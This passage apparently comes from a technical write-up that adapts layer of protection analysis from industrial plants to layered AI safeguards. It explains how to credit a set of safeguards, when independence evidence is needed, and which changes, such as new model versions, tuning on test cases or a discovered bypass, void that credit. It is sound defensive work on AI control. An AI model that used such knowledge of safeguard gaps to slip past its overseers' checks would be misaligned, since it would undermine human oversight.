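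Analysts can then treat the whole set of safeguards as a single layer in a layer of protection analysis (LOPA), using the upper limit on the set's failure probability. To multiply this by the failure probability of another protection, such as a backup that the agent cannot delete, they still need evidence that the set and the other protection fail independently.

### Changes that void the credit

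Plants give credit to a protection layer only if they control changes to it. The same condition makes sense for AI safeguards, because developers can change them far more easily than a plant can change a valve.

| Change | What the assessor has to do |
|---|---|
| New model version, prompt, rule set or blocking threshold | Repeat the joint test |
| New tools, users or tasks for the agent | Collect representative cases and repeat the joint test |
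| Developers tune a safeguard on the test cases | Repeat the joint test with new cases |
| Reviewers leave or receive more referrals than they can handle | Count referrals as misses |
| Somebody finds a reliable way past every safeguard | Withdraw credit against attackers until a new attack test succeeds in showing that the gap is closed |

Even a small change that improves one safeguard can weaken the set, because the new version may miss more of the cases that the other safeguards also miss. Until the set has been retested, it should get only as much credit as the best safeguard that the change did not affect. For example, if a provider replaces the model behind a judge, the measured miss rate of an unchanged rule layer still applies. If the provider does not disclose which model version answers each request, the operator cannot tell when the judge's earlier test results stop applying.
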